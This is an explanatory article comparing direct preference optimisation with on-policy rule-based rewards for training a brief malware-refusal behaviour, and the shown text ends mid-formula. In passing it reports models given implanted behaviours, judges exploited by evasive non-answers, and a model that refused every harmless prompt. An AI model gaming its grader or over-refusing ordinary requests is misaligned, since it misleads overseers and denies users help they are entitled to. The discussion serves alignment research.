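# Direct preference optimisation and on-policy rule-based rewards: how each trains a behaviour into a language model, and which does so more faithfully

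## The two training methods and what a faithful result would be

Developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO) and on-policy rule-based training to make a language model that already writes fluent text behave as a written description intends. DPO uses a fixed collection of paired responses, where a person or another model has marked the better response in each pair. In on-policy rule-based training, the model writes its own responses during training, and a program or a second model scores each one against a written rule. The two methods can produce different behaviour from the same description, and the more faithful method is the one that produces behaviour closer to what the description's author meant.

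One such description, applied here to requests for malware, is *decline this kind of request briefly, without judging the user, and answer harmless look-alikes*. It condenses a policy that Mu, Helyar and colleagues trained into chat models at OpenAI and reported in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Under that policy, a good refusal contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, while borderline prompts, such as a request to classify harmful text, should get a full answer. *XSTest* (2023), a small hand-written test set, covers the look-alikes. It includes safe prompts that over-cautious models refuse, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program.

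### Probabilities, rewards and the reference model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A language model produces a response by drawing tokens one at a time, each with a probability that depends on the tokens before it. If "I" has probability 0.5 as the first token, "can't" 0.4 after it and "help" 0.9 after both, the three together have probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same malware request may get a curt refusal on one occasion and a lecture on the next. The model's behaviour is therefore the way it spreads probability over possible responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert,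 2025) calls the model in training, viewed this way, the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of material. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its token probabilities, so that some responses become more likely and others less likely, since the probabilities sum to one. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that shortens refusals of malware requests may also change how the model answers a question about Python.

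The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey of training methods, shows that SFT raises the probability of every token in every example, giving each token equal weight. SFT includes no examples of responses to avoid. DPO and on-policy training usually come after SFT.

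Before either begins, the developer saves a frozen copy of the model, the *reference model*, and measures the policy's drift against it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a malware request has only two possible responses, a brief refusal and a lecture, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training changes the policy's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. An unchanged policy would have a divergence of zero.

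A *reward* is a number attached to a response, higher for better ones. It may come from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which response people would choose. A rule-based reward comes instead from explicit criteria, checked by either a *verifier* (an ordinary program) or a *judge* (a language model that grades against written criteria). For example, a verifier can count the words in a refusal, but deciding whether the refusal is judgemental towards the user requires a judge.

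Lambert gives the standard target of this kind of training as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The larger the constant β, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less it can change to increase reward. This penalty helps preserve the many useful abilities the policy starts with, which unrestrained optimisation for reward can destroy. DPO has the same target but doesn't compute a separate reward. It increases the *margin*, which is the change in the better response's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same change for the worse response. In the two-response example, the brief refusal's log-probability has risen by ln 1.8, about 0.59, and the lecture's has fallen by about 1.61, so the margin is 2.2.

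### One training item under each method

A DPO item is a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. For a malware request, the chosen response might be "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and the rejected one might be a paragraph-long lecture calling the request reprehensible. For the Python question, the chosen response would be the right command and the rejected one would be a refusal. Both pairs are complete before training starts, and neither contains the rule. The policy learns the specification only from the pairs somebody thought to include, and the rejected lecture may be something this policy would never have written.

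An item for on-policy rule-based training has a prompt and some criteria, but no response. Suppose the policy writes four responses to the malware request, of which two are brief refusals, one is a lecture, and one is working code. A judge then answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it states an inability to comply, criticises the user's morals, or supplies any part of what the user asked for. Mu and colleagues call the statements behind these questions propositions, and they combine the answers into a score. The two brief refusals would score well and the others badly. An algorithm such as PPO or GRPO, which compares each response with the others for the same prompt, then makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The slightly changed policy writes the responses for the next step. The Python question is handled the same way, but with the criteria reversed so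 that a refusal loses points.

### Three differences, and training runs that separate them

The two methods differ in where the training responses come from, what supplies the signal about them, and the loss, which is the formula that converts the signal into a change of weights. Comparing the standard versions changes all three at once. If the rule-based model follows the specification better, that result alone would not show whether the fresh responses, the explicit rule or the algorithm is responsible. The survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues divides the methods slightly differently, into the source of the data, a coefficient for how hard and in which direction each token is pushed, and a stabiliser such as the KL penalty. Their coefficient combines signal and loss, but it is better to separate them here because a written rule can supply the signal for either loss.

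Two pairs of terms describe the source of the responses, and writers often conflate them. *Offline* and *online* refer to when the responses are generated. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat this as a matter of degree. They use one copy of the model to generate responses and train another, and $s$ is the number of training steps between updates of the generating copy. Training is online when $s = 1$ and offline when $s$ is infinite, since all responses then come from the initial model. Values in between, such as 5, 10 or 100, make it *semi-online*.

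A response is *on-policy* if the current policy wrote it and *off-policy* if another model or an earlier version did. A batch that the starting model writes for its own training is on-policy at the first step, then grows stale as the policy changes. Usage is loose, though. Lambert notes that work on preference tuning often uses "on-policy" for responses from the checkpoint that enters the training stage, even after the policy has moved far from it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states in a footnote that the methods it studies are strictly only partially online, because they collect data in batches. The strict sense matters when comparing methods, because staleness might help explain a difference between them. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, an earlier web chapter, gives reliance on responses from previous or other models as a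 leading suspected reason why DPO has a lower ceiling than online training.

Several methods combine features of both, which makes it possible to change one thing at a time. *Online DPO* keeps the DPO loss but builds each pair from responses the policy has just written. The signal used to choose between responses can also be changed independently. For mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues used a verifier to sort the responses into correct and incorrect, then picked the chosen response at random from the correct ones and the rejected response at random from the incorrect ones. For open-ended chat, they ranked responses with a learned reward model and paired the best with the worst. A developer could do the same with the malware rule by having the policy write eight refusals, asking a judge which of them comply with the rule, and pairing one that passes with one that fails.

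| Training run | Who writes the responses | What supplies the signal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Other models or earlier versions, before training | Stored labels | DPO |
| Offline DPO, mathematics | The starting model, before training | Verifier | DPO |
| Online DPO, mathematics | The current policy | Verifier | DPO |
| Online DPO, chat | The current policy | Learned reward model | DPO |
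| GRPO, mathematics | The current policy | Verifier | GRPO |
| Rule-based safety training at OpenAI | The current policy | Judge plus learned reward model | PPO |

On mathematics, offline and online DPO differ only in the responses they train on, and online DPO and GRPO differ only in the loss. Real rule-based runs seldom use a rule score alone. In the last row, for example, Mu and colleagues added theirs to the score of a reward model trained for helpfulness.

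Even a designed experiment rarely isolates one variable perfectly. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss in both runs, a close relative of DPO's, and changed only where the responses came from. But the new responses needed new labels. The offline run used stored preference pairs directly, while the online run used labels from a preference model trained on those same pairs, which put an extra model between the data and the policy.

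### Five checks of faithfulness

A faithful result is a model that does what the author of the specification meant, in the places the author meant, and is otherwise the model it was before. That breaks down into five things to check:

1. *Expression rate*: the share of responses that show the behaviour where the author wants it. Here, how many malware requests meet with a brief refusal free of judgement.
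2. *Leakage*: the appearance of the behaviour where the author does not want it, such as a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process.
3. *Transfer*: whether the behaviour holds up in situations absent from training, for instance in another language, or when the request sits in the middle of a long document.
4. *Fit to the intention*: whether a good score on the measure goes with the conduct the author had in mind.
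5. *Preservation*: whether everything else about the model has stayed much the same.

Expression and leakage are the easiest to quantify. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured both in *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately give a known behaviour in order to study it. One group, for example, mentions submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. The researchers measured expression as the fraction of responses that showed the behaviour on a fixed set of triggering prompts, and leakage as the same fraction on control prompts. Leakage averaged 0.14% across the trained models and never exceeded 1.0%, compared with 0.02% for models without the training. It reached 12.5% in models that were only instructed to behave this way. None of the training methods was on-policy and rule-based, so the figures do not rank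 the two methods, but they give a sense of how low leakage can go.

How low leakage looks depends heavily on the control prompts. A model trained to refuse malware requests would show almost no leakage on questions about cooking, but it would fail on harmless prompts that resemble malware requests. Mu and colleagues saw an extreme case. Their first model trained on human safety comparisons achieved a "perfect" safety score and refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. They traced this to the comparison data, in which too few examples ranked a refusal of a harmless prompt as bad, so the reward model scored refusals of those prompts almost as highly as helpful answers. The policy had trained on its own responses with PPO throughout, but the reward signal was faulty.

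Testing transfer requires prompts from outside the training distribution. A policy that reacts to the word "malware" could have a high expression rate and low leakage on familiar prompts, then fail when a user describes the program without naming it. Szablewski and colleagues measured expression on held-out prompts from the same source as the training data, which shows little more than that the model has not memorised its examples. Mu and colleagues also used public prompts, with 198 safe ones from *XSTest* and 790 unsafe ones from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations.

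Fit to the intention is harder to measure, because any measurement of it is itself a proxy. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Tang and colleagues observed this directly by treating one preference model as the truth and training on a less reliable substitute. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its performance by the true standard rose and then fell. This happened with both offline and online responses, so using fresh responses does not correct a flawed training signal.

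Judges bring the same problem into rule-based training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions define a refusal partly by its stock phrases. Used alone, such a judge might pass a response that avoids those phrases but tells the user nothing. The paper averages the judge's verdict with a score from a reward model that favours helpful answers, which discourages this evasion. The worst level of the paper's five-level scale of refusal severity covers both moralising and refusing safe neighbouring requests. In the malware example those are separate failures, one of style and one of leakage, and a single grade would hide which had occurred. Mu and colleagues faced a related risk because they reused the propositions from their reward in their internal evaluation, so a model that had learnt to exploit the judge's mistakes could have scored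 well on both. They therefore had people who knew the policy grade responses without knowing which model had written them.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) say in *How to train your model organism* that preservation is the check that studies of model organisms most often leave out. They call a high expression rate "necessary but not sufficient" and compare two models with false beliefs about baking cakes. Both models show the target behaviour about 71% of the time, but in ordinary conversation one responds normally and the other degenerates into repeating itself. The paper recommends testing general knowledge and chat quality alongside the behaviour, and checking whether a classifier can tell the trained model's written reasoning from the original's.

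KL divergence also indicates the same thing and takes less work to measure, but it is an average over whatever prompts the developer uses, so it can hide large changes on a small share of them. A policy can stay close to its reference model on ten thousand everyday prompts and still have changed completely on the few hundred that contain the word "kill".

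## How DPO turns preference pairs into a change in the model

Before DPO, developers who trained on human comparisons usually fitted a reward model to the comparisons, then ran an algorithm such as PPO to increase the reward. This two-stage procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with one loss on the stored comparisons. The loss needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training, yet under certain assumptions it has the same optimum as RLHF.

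### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the target that DPO shares with reward-based training, the average reward minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ that the policy $\pi$ generates. The reward is $r(x,y)$, the reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

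The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit inside one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution over responses, but its values needn't sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, corrects this and gives a proper distribution:

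$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

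In the earlier two-response example, the reference model gives the brief refusal and the lecture a probability of 0.5 each. If β is 0.1 and the refusal's reward is 0.22 higher, the optimal policy makes the refusal about nine times ($e^{2.2}$) as likely as the lecture, so the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. If β were 1, the same difference in reward would change them only to about 0.55 and 0.45.

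This formula isn't a practical training method, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues used it in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The link to preference pairs comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of someone preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

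$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $\sigma$ turns any number, here the difference between two rewards, into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Substituting the rearranged reward into this formula puts $\beta \log Z(x)$ into both rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two terms are equal and cancel in the subtraction. This eliminates the intractable sum $Z(x)$, so the preference probability depends only on the optimal policy and the reference model.

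The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Each response then has an *implicit reward*, the score that the policy in effect assigns to it by making it more or less likely than the reference model does:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the winner and the loser), the loss is

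$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ now runs over the stored pairs, and the difference inside $\sigma$ is β times the margin.

The loss requires four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a developer can save memory by calculating its log-probabilities in advance, as Lambert points out. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

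### What one update does

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For the DPO loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

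The second bracket pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected response is the better one. At the start of training the policy matches the reference model, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.018 for a pair whose scaled margin reaches 4, and rises to 0.982 for one whose margin reaches −4. Training therefore shifts towards the pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

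"Wrong" here refers to how the policy has changed from the reference model, not to what it would actually write. If the reference model already makes the brief refusal a hundred times likelier than the lecture, the pair's weight still starts at 0.5. If the lecture starts out much likelier, the pair's weight can shrink to almost nothing while the lecture remains the likelier response.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one without this weight. On summarisation it produced text that repeated the word "when" dozens of times. They attributed this to lowering probabilities without constraint, since a log-probability has no lower bound.

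Within a pair, the weight applies to whole responses, and a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If both responses open with "I'm sorry, I can't", those tokens contribute equally to the two sums and cancel, so the update acts only from the first difference onwards. Every later token in the chosen response gets the same weight, whether or not it is relevant to the preference. Even so, training on many pairs can single out the tokens that matter. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) took a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation and inserted a false salary and a false job level. When they calculated a DPO-trained model's implicit reward token by token, it changed mainly at the two errors. The example was hand-picked, so it does not show how often this happens.

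### Two outcomes with the same loss

The loss depends only on the margin, so very different changes in the policy can produce the same loss. Both cases below use β = 0.1.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in chosen log-probability | +3 | −2 |
| Change in rejected log-probability | −5 | −10 |
| Margin | 8 | 8 |
| Scaled margin (β × margin) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| Chosen response | about 20 times likelier | about 7 times less likely |
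| Rejected response | about 150 times less likely | about 22,000 times less likely |

Suppose the reference model gave a brief refusal a probability of 0.02 and a lecture 0.05. In case A, the refusal rises to about 0.40. In case B, it falls to about 0.003 and the lecture falls almost to zero, so nearly all of the 0.07 that the two responses held has moved to responses outside the pair. Those might be equally good refusals worded differently, or they might be working malware. The gradient weight is 0.31 in both cases, so the loss does not favour A over B. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes chosen responses losing probability in real DPO runs.

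### Where the pairs come from

The preference pairs are the model's only information about the rule, so any other consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses affects the loss in the same way as the intended one.

In the original recipe, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt and people choose the better one. In public datasets, the responses often come from another source. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected with an undisclosed language model. They therefore fine-tuned another model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference, to bring the reference closer to the model that wrote the pairs.

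A human label records which response was better, but not why. In one of those conversations, a user asks for help with an essay on the civil rights movement, and the chosen response opens by doubting that it can write an essay at all. DPO trains the model towards the whole chosen response, including the doubt, even though the label means only that this response was better than the rejected one. Human labels also reflect the raters' disagreements and their general tastes, such as preferences about length or politeness. When people compared summaries from DPO and PPO for the same study, two raters agreed only 65% of the time.

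When a verifier labels responses, each label depends on a single criterion. The same study took a similar approach with a sentiment classifier, a small model that estimates how positive a text is. The policy wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, and the classifier's scores determined which continuation was preferred in each of the six possible pairs. For malware refusals, a program could mark a response as chosen if it has fewer than 20 words and rejected otherwise. Differences in tone unrelated to length would then mostly average out across the pairs, but traits that make a response more likely to pass the check would not. For example, very short refusals may tend to be rude, in which case the pairs would teach rudeness along with brevity.

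Pairs can also come from the model's own responses, ranked by a judge or reward model. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers drew four responses to each prompt from the model after SFT, had another language model score them, and paired the highest with the lowest. For helpfulness data, they kept a prompt only if the best response scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They also discarded pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because the policy could otherwise learn length instead of quality.

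Pairing the best response with the worst is only one option. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) takes responses from seven points in the range of rewards, which makes 21 kinds of pair, and trains a separate policy on each kind. Because one model writes both responses in a pair, they share a vocabulary and a general style, and differ in fewer accidental ways. The pairs still reflect the judge's own preferences, however, and they can contain only responses that the model happens to produce when sampled. If it writes a brief, non-judgemental refusal 5% of the time, four samples will include one for only about 19% of prompts. *Online DPO* repeats the sampling as the policy changes.

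The other common methods contrast two sources, and the label simply records which source wrote the response. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible policy, the result has an exact form. Let $\pi_w$ be the source of the chosen responses and $\pi_l$ the source of the rejected ones. The best guess at which of two responses is the chosen one depends on how much likelier each is under $\pi_w$ than under $\pi_l$. Setting DPO's implicit reward equal to the logarithm of that ratio gives

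$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling". The ratio covers everything in which the two sources differ, and with β = 0.1 it is raised to the tenth power. A response that is 1.2 times as likely from the chosen source gains about sixfold on one that is equally likely from both. Real runs usually stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it.

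One way to create such a contrast is to have the same model answer each prompt twice, with and without a written instruction, and label the instructed response as chosen. The instruction can be one sentence about malware or a whole written constitution. The uninstructed model is also the reference model, so with β = 1 the formula gives the instructed model's behaviour without the instruction in the prompt. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives the general result that when the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, DPO reproduces the distribution that the chosen responses came from. With β = 0.1 the optimum goes far beyond the instructed model, because a response that the instruction makes twice as likely becomes about a thousand times as likely before rescaling.

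Training on these pairs teaches the model every effect of the instruction, including unintended ones. An instruction to refuse briefly might also shorten answers to the Python question. If the instructed model wrongly refuses that question, the label marks the refusal as chosen. Szablewski and colleagues found that instructed models can leak far more than trained ones, so a developer would need to filter such pairs or leave them out.

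Pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's takes even less work, since the developer needs neither a rule nor a judge. The two models differ in skill, but also in formatting, favourite phrases and refusal habits. *DCRM* (2025), which sorts preference datasets by the source of their responses and labels, notes that some datasets always mark the stronger model's response as chosen. This contrast suits the malware rule poorly, because a stronger model may well lecture more.

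For general ability, though, the contrast between chosen and rejected responses can be surprisingly effective. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from two smaller models. When the chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained model scored an average of 0.4 points higher than one trained with Tülu 3, a published recipe whose chosen responses were produced with help from much stronger models. Chosen responses from another small model raised accuracy on school mathematics by 5.5 points, even though the small model was worse at the task than the model being trained.

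That finding seems to contradict *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which holds that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. The formula suggests why both can be right. When the rejected responses come from the reference model, the policy moves towards the source of the chosen responses. When they come from a third, weaker model, training adds the difference between the chosen source and the weaker model to the policy's existing ability, which can make the policy better than either.

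Researchers also disagree about how large the contrast should be. A wide gap makes the label reliable but brings in more incidental differences, while two nearly identical responses isolate the target but are harder to label. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) instead proposes that, if the chosen responses come from the reference model, the rejected ones should come from a model that differs from it in the opposite direction to the target. For the malware rule, the chosen responses could come from a reference model that already refuses fairly well, and the rejected ones from a second model instructed to moralise.

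### When DPO and reward-based training share an optimum

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF arrive at the same policy from the same pairs if three conditions hold. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of reward functions, the network must be able to represent the optimal policy, and both procedures must reach their optimum. The result holds regardless of how many pairs there are or how well they cover the possible responses.

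This result applies to two of the three differences between the methods: who writes the responses and which loss is used. When the conditions hold, neither changes the optimum. The theorem compares methods that use the same training signal, a set of preference pairs, so the result doesn't extend to a reward calculated from a written rule, which can contain information that no pair conveys.

The shared optimum is the right one only if people's preferences also follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 90% of people prefer the brief refusal to the lecture. The loss is then lowest at a scaled margin of 2.2, which is a margin of 22 when β is 0.1, and widening the margin further raises the loss. If everyone prefers the refusal, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin is best. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023),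 the researchers who proposed IPO, a related loss, argued that DPO then overfits the pairs and ignores the KL penalty. A verifier always gives the same verdict on the same response, so pairs built from its verdicts also have no finite best margin.

Rafailov and colleagues' proof that DPO can represent any such preferences requires the reference model to give every response some probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the implicit reward is unreliable where that probability is very small. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are not equivalent whenever the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly. For example, with β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.8, the optimal policy raises the chosen response's log-probability by 8 relative to the rejected one's. If the chosen response started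 10 behind, it is still 2 behind, and the policy writes the rejected response about seven times as often.

But the optimum of RLHF has exactly the same shortfall, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the model prefers. Their example therefore doesn't distinguish DPO's optimum from RLHF's. It does show that the DPO loss can fall steadily while the model continues to prefer the response labelled worse, which is a danger in practice.

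The condition about what the network can represent is the most likely to fail, because a policy has far fewer weights than there are possible responses and so can't adjust each response independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example with three responses. In terms of the malware request, suppose a brief refusal has a reward of 3, a lecture 2 and working code 1, and all three are equally likely at first. The policy has a single adjustable number, and raising the lecture's probability necessarily lowers the refusal's. If nearly all the pairs compare lectures with code, DPO fits them by making lectures more likely, and the refusal becomes the least likely response despite having the highest reward. With β = 2, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.88, even though every label was correct. Two-stage RLHF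 would first learn the three rewards from the same comparisons and then look for the best available policy, so its average reward could not fall. DPO's outcome in this case depends on how often each comparison appears, which is usually an accident of data collection.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that either RLHF or DPO can have the advantage. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is too limited, and DPO does at least as well when only the reward model is. Fresh samples don't always close the gap in the first case, which suggests that the loss causes it. With limited data, training a separate reward model has an advantage if only a few features of a response matter. In the paper's example, the reward model's error grows roughly with the number of relevant features, while DPO's grows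 with the total number.

DPO and PPO share an optimum, but training may not reach it. In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods over 22 training runs, and DPO obtained more reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the true classifier's scores. PPO then had a perfect signal and the same objective, so its shortfall came from the optimisation.

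## What preference pairs leave undetermined

The optimum that DPO shares with reward-based training depends on a reward for every possible response, but each preference pair only compares two written responses. As case B in the worked example showed, the loss can fall while both responses lose probability, and the loss doesn't determine which other responses gain that probability.

### A response outside the data

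Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reduce the problem to three possible responses and a single preference pair. In terms of the malware request, the pair prefers a brief refusal to a lecture, and the third response, working code, appears nowhere in the data. The reference model gives the refusal and the lecture a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the code. If the policy gives the refusal probability $a$ and the lecture probability $b$, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

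$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is above zero. A policy that always refuses briefly achieves this, but so does one that writes malware nine times out of ten:

| | Brief refusal (chosen) | Lecture (rejected) | Working code (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
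| A policy with zero DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PPO can't produce the result in the middle row. It trains on responses the policy has just generated, so if the policy began to write code, that code would incur an infinite KL penalty, because the reference model gives it a probability of zero. DPO's derivation starts from the same penalty, but the loss keeps only the reference model's log-probabilities for the two stored responses, so it never evaluates the code.

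The example depends on the code having a reference probability of exactly zero. A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, so a high enough reward can overcome the prohibition. If the code's reference probability were 0.001 and β were 0.1, the code would become as likely as the refusal once its reward was about 0.62 higher. A reward model fitted to this one pair could give the code that much extra reward, since the pair contains no information about code. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models misjudge unfamiliar responses too. In a test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, both their DPO policy and their reward model overrated some responses missing from the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's penalty kept these responses unlikely. PPO has this advantage because it trains on responses sampled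 from the model itself, and a penalty can only restrain a response that is sampled during training.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give a more general account, proving that the DPO loss also follows from a different problem that penalises drift only on the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, which is likely when the data contains two responses out of billions, the optimum of this second problem cuts every response in the data, including the chosen one, to at most 37% of its reference probability. Since both problems produce the same loss, minimising it doesn't guarantee that training will limit drift across all responses, as the original derivation assumed.

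### When the chosen response loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training, even as the loss falls. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Both kinds occur in very simple conditions. The researchers trained models on a single prompt asking whether they agreed with a statement, and each response was one token long. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to harmless variants such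 as lower-case "yes".

DPO can raise the score of a token that is in neither response because of how a model scores tokens. The model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by how well that token's own vector aligns with it. On a one-token pair, DPO pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two vectors share cancels out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chosen token "No" is (2, 1), the rejected token "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1), where the first number represents negativity. The push is then in the direction (−1, 1), which changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in the proportions −1, −3 and +3. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

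For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar a pair looks to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

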